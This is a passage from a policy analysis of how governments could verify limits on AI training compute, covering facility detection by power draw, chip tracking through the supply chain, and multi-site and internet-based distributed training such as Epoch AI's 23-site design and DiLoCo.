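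A site that stays at 10 megawatts should fall further behind the frontier. Better chips increase its computing power only 1.4-fold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Even so, if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, 10,000 H100s will be able to reproduce the results of a 10^26 FLOP run after about 13 months of progress, or after about six months if it improves tenfold a year.

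Satellite images show a site's cooling equipment but not how much computation it does, so more computation fits under the 10-megawatt mark as chips improve. In five years, a site of that size could do more than five times as much computation as it can now. The amount also depends on whose chips it uses. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 21 megawatts, so a hidden facility with that capacity would be easier to find if it used Chinese chips.

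Whether governments could enforce a treaty by looking for buildings depends on where they set the limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a firm ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre both chose 10^27. The table uses one kilowatt per H100, as Koopmanschap and Barten do.

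| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 330 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 3 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 330 MW |

Satellites would be enough only for the highest limit, which would permit training runs more than twice the size of Grok 3's. If dangerous models take less compute than that, governments need a lower limit and would have to find sites that open research has so far failed to find.

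### Tracking chips instead of buildings

This is the main reason several authors prefer to track chips. A chip that inspectors registered at the factory stays registered whether it ends up in a cluster of 100,000 or 100. Scher and Thiergart add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity governments want to regulate, and that developers may learn to make many separate data centers work as one.

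Very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored data center. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. A secret chip factory would be far bigger than the data center it supplied, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding it.

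Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Later chips could report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, though manufacturers would first have to make the chips harder to tamper with.

Barnett considers newly produced chips much easier to track than those already sold, especially if the sold chips were smuggled or sit in military data centers that no government wants to open to a rival. For now, a relatively small number of large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, which would help inspectors. He expects the number of chips outside these centers to grow unless governments intervene, and thinks this would be hard to reverse.

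Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Reproducing a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days takes about 33,000 H100s today. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same result would take 11,000 in a year, 3,700 in two years and 1,200 in three. A few thousand untracked chips that look harmless when an agreement begins could therefore be enough for a violation two years later, even if no new chips are made. This gives governments that plan to rely on tracking a strong reason to start registering chips before they need the agreement.

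Tracking would also eventually fail if the number of chips needed kept falling. One H100 could be enough in about nine and a half years if the number fell threefold a year, or in about four and a half if it fell tenfold a year. Barnett thinks regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card was enough. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis.

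New kinds of hardware could weaken tracking sooner. Barnett says someone might learn to make AI chips without today's enormous factories, but considers this unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Photonic or analog processors would pose a milder version of the same problem if companies could make them in older factories that inspectors don't watch. The number of new suppliers inspectors had to find would matter more than the electricity these processors saved.

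## Training across several sites

A developer can also split a training run among several sites, which spreads out the footprint without shrinking it. For a government, the important questions are how small each site can be and how many companies could build and connect such sites.

### How sites share one run

Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. With data parallelism, every site keeps a complete copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. The result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

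The sites have to exchange gradients after every step, which takes roughly

exchange time = delay in the fiber + (number of parameters × 16 bits) / bandwidth

The delay between sites is about five microseconds per kilometer, but bandwidth is usually the bigger problem. Over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take 27 minutes to send, and a run can need hundreds of thousands of steps.

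Developers can also divide a model's layers, or even single matrix multiplications, among chips. The chips must then exchange data many times within a training step, so they need shorter and faster connections. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined these methods with data parallelism to train Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta split matrix multiplications only among nearby chips and used data parallelism between buildings. About 11 percent of the network traffic traveled between buildings.

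### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) presents the most detailed public design for a much larger split. The design places hypothetical data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each plant has about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, for a total of ten gigawatts.

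In 100 days these sites could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. It also had to assume a batch size, because beyond a certain point a larger batch hardly improves the gradient. Extrapolating from published experiments, it put that point at 1.1 billion tokens. The timing follows from there:

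- The run needs 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps.
- Each step can last 100 days / 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds.
- To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, each exchange has to take less than about 250 milliseconds.
- The delay in the fiber is 24 milliseconds, and sending the gradient takes about 190 more.

Sending that much data so quickly takes a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

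| | One campus | 23 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| GPUs | 3.7 million | 3.7 million |
| Power of the largest site | 10 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Length of the run | 100 days | Up to 105 days |
| Buildings and server racks | $240 billion | $240 billion |
| Network between sites | – | $0.4 billion |

Even the smallest of the 23 plants has slightly more spare power than the 300 megawatts that Colossus needed in early 2025, and the median plant has 384 megawatts to spare. In two cases, two plants are within about a kilometer of each other, so the run would occupy 21 separate places.

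The assumption about batch size is the most likely to cause problems. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of what the design needs. If larger batches did not help, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the exchanges could make the run almost 80 percent longer. Extra bandwidth could reduce that increase to 9 percent at best, because the delay in the fiber would remain. These figures are worst cases, because developers can reduce the time chips spend waiting by sending the gradients for some layers while the chips are still working on others.

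In Epoch AI's example, each token uses only 4 trillion of the model's 72 trillion parameters, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all of them. Li and colleagues found that for models of this type, dividing the layers between buildings can work better than data parallelism as the number of specialized parts grows.

If the design works at ten gigawatts, the network should be even less of an obstacle for larger runs. Suppose a developer splits additional compute evenly between a larger model and more data, and the useful batch size grows with the square root of the data. For runs of the same length, the bandwidth needed grows as compute^0.75, so ten times the compute would need only 5.6 times the bandwidth.

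### Why large campuses come first

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get one. Links between sites can fail, and software for training across sites is harder to write. A company would also need permits in many states for the sites and the cables between them. A campus is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that distant sites can, and some that they can't.

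Utilities prefer several smaller contracts to one enormous one, because they could find other customers more easily if an AI company went bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt. It expects training runs above ten gigawatts to use networks of sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

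Companies already seem to be preparing to train across several sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. Li and colleagues say power limits will push Meta to use regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart.

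If developers link distant sites, the size of the largest single site will become a worse guide to the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI's projection that the record sites of 2028 will fall below the power trend could therefore come true even if training runs keep growing.

### What companies have linked so far

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in several data centers, with data parallelism between them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach using several groups of 8,960 chips. Epoch AI guesses that the groups were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps on one campus, and needed 20 to 200 megawatts in total. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), this system made useful progress 93 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the smaller first Gemini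 run. The difference may be due more to the number of chips than to the distance between them, since more chips mean more failures.

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example, Meta's Muse Wonder, which it reports was trained on the first phase of a supercluster in New Albany, Ohio. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings, with miles of fiber between them, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. A run like this uses many buildings, but an inspector would still find all of them in one town.

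Nvidia has tested a much greater distance, training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half near Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. Signals took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, and training ran at over 96 percent of its single-site speed. This is hard to reconcile with *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which calls frontier training "inherently site-bound" because chips that work together tolerate only about a millisecond of delay. That limit is realistic for chips that share a matrix multiplication, but not for data parallelism.

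The delay Nvidia measured was twice what 1,000 kilometers of fiber should cause, because real cables take detours and pass through other equipment. Doubling the delay in Epoch AI's design would bring each exchange to about 240 milliseconds, just within the limit. But Nvidia's test was much smaller than Epoch AI's design, with two sites of 1,536 GPUs each instead of 23 sites averaging 160,000.

Microsoft has gone further in construction by connecting its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", but this is a statement of intent and weaker evidence than a finished model. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says a single Fairwater site can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Lee expects the Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale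 runs a month by the end of 2027.

Smaller developers have had less success training on chips spread across sites. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers rented from several cloud companies and repeatedly moved their work to wherever they could get enough connected chips in one place. They say capacity split across regions is no substitute for a single cluster. Long-distance training may therefore favor companies that can pay for their own fiber.

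### Exchanging updates less often

Google researchers developed a method called DiLoCo to reduce the need for special cables. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it communicates. It then sends out the changes in its parameters, and the average of these changes across sites serves as one large gradient. Communicating every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic 100-fold. But the copies drift apart between communications, which can make the final model worse.

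In a newer version, the sites no longer wait for one another, so if one fails, the others carry on. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the model into 24 fragments. At every step, each site sends one fragment to a central program and receives an updated one while its chips keep working. The central program combines the fragments that arrive within a short window and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

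*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing links between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over such links. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

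The quality of the resulting models is less certain. In Google's tests, models with up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as conventionally trained ones, and *MuLoCo* reports competitive results for a related method with 15 billion parameters. But in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a small model trained on three supercomputers was clearly worse than one trained centrally. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the centrally trained model. The supercomputers communicated only every 1,000 steps, far less often than Google's sites did.

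All of these runs are small. Google's test of a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less than a 10^26 FLOP run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* argues that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, but Google would have to show this at a much larger scale.

Reliability gives large developers a reason to adopt such methods even on one campus. Lee and colleagues report one interruption for about every 47,000 GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a run on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. A conventional system that could continue without the failed chips did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for eight independent groups of chips. If developers adopt these methods for reliability,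 they will also have most of the software they need to train in several regions.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Some small companies want to train models on computers that belong to many people and are connected by the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) treats this as a separate problem because home connections are much slower than dedicated fiber. At a typical upload speed, training a model like DeepSeek V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

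Smaller training runs are practical across several sites when computers exchange updates infrequently and compress the gradients. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers that ran separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

The compute used in the largest internet training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. These runs have used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than the largest conventional runs, whose compute grows about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

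Epoch AI doubts that the trend can continue for that long. It expects engineers to solve the bandwidth problem, but thinks projects will struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak computing power. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger.

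Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three. The largest internet run would then use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. By then, frontier runs would be about 20 times larger if they kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level. Internet runs also waste some compute. According to Epoch AI, splitting a run among eight participants is equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute, and splitting it among 10,000 could be equivalent to having six times less. Its conclusion that these projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade seems right.

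Decentralized training projects could still reproduce older capabilities. A run the size of Folding@home would match the training compute Byrnes cites for GPT-4. Epoch AI points out that rules relying on large data centers cannot cover models small enough to train this way. At least for now, the projects are easy to notice because they advertise for participants.

### Who would own the sites

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who helped develop the model of access and performance effects, think worries about multi-site training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to supply a frontier run, even if they combine several locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute and could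 share that information. Each site, and the construction of cables between sites, would still be too big to keep secret.

The strongest part of this argument concerns ownership, because it holds however a company arranges its chips. A government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model would add up each owner's chips across all its sites instead of looking for the largest building. In Epoch AI's design, one company would still have to pay for $240 billion in buildings and servers.

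The argument about cables is weaker now that Google has trained a model, though a small one, over ordinary links between data centers. Transformer also reports a worry about reinforcement learning, because chips can generate attempts at tasks with far less communication than pre-training needs. Prime Intellect has already used more than 800 contributed machines to generate attempts for training a 32-billion-parameter model. If this kind of training takes up a larger share of compute, big sites and new fiber will become less reliable signs of a frontier run. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning was still too poorly understood to be sure.

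The figure of a dozen companies also applies only to frontier training runs. The access effect will keep increasing the number of companies that can train models with older capabilities, whether their chips are at one site or several.
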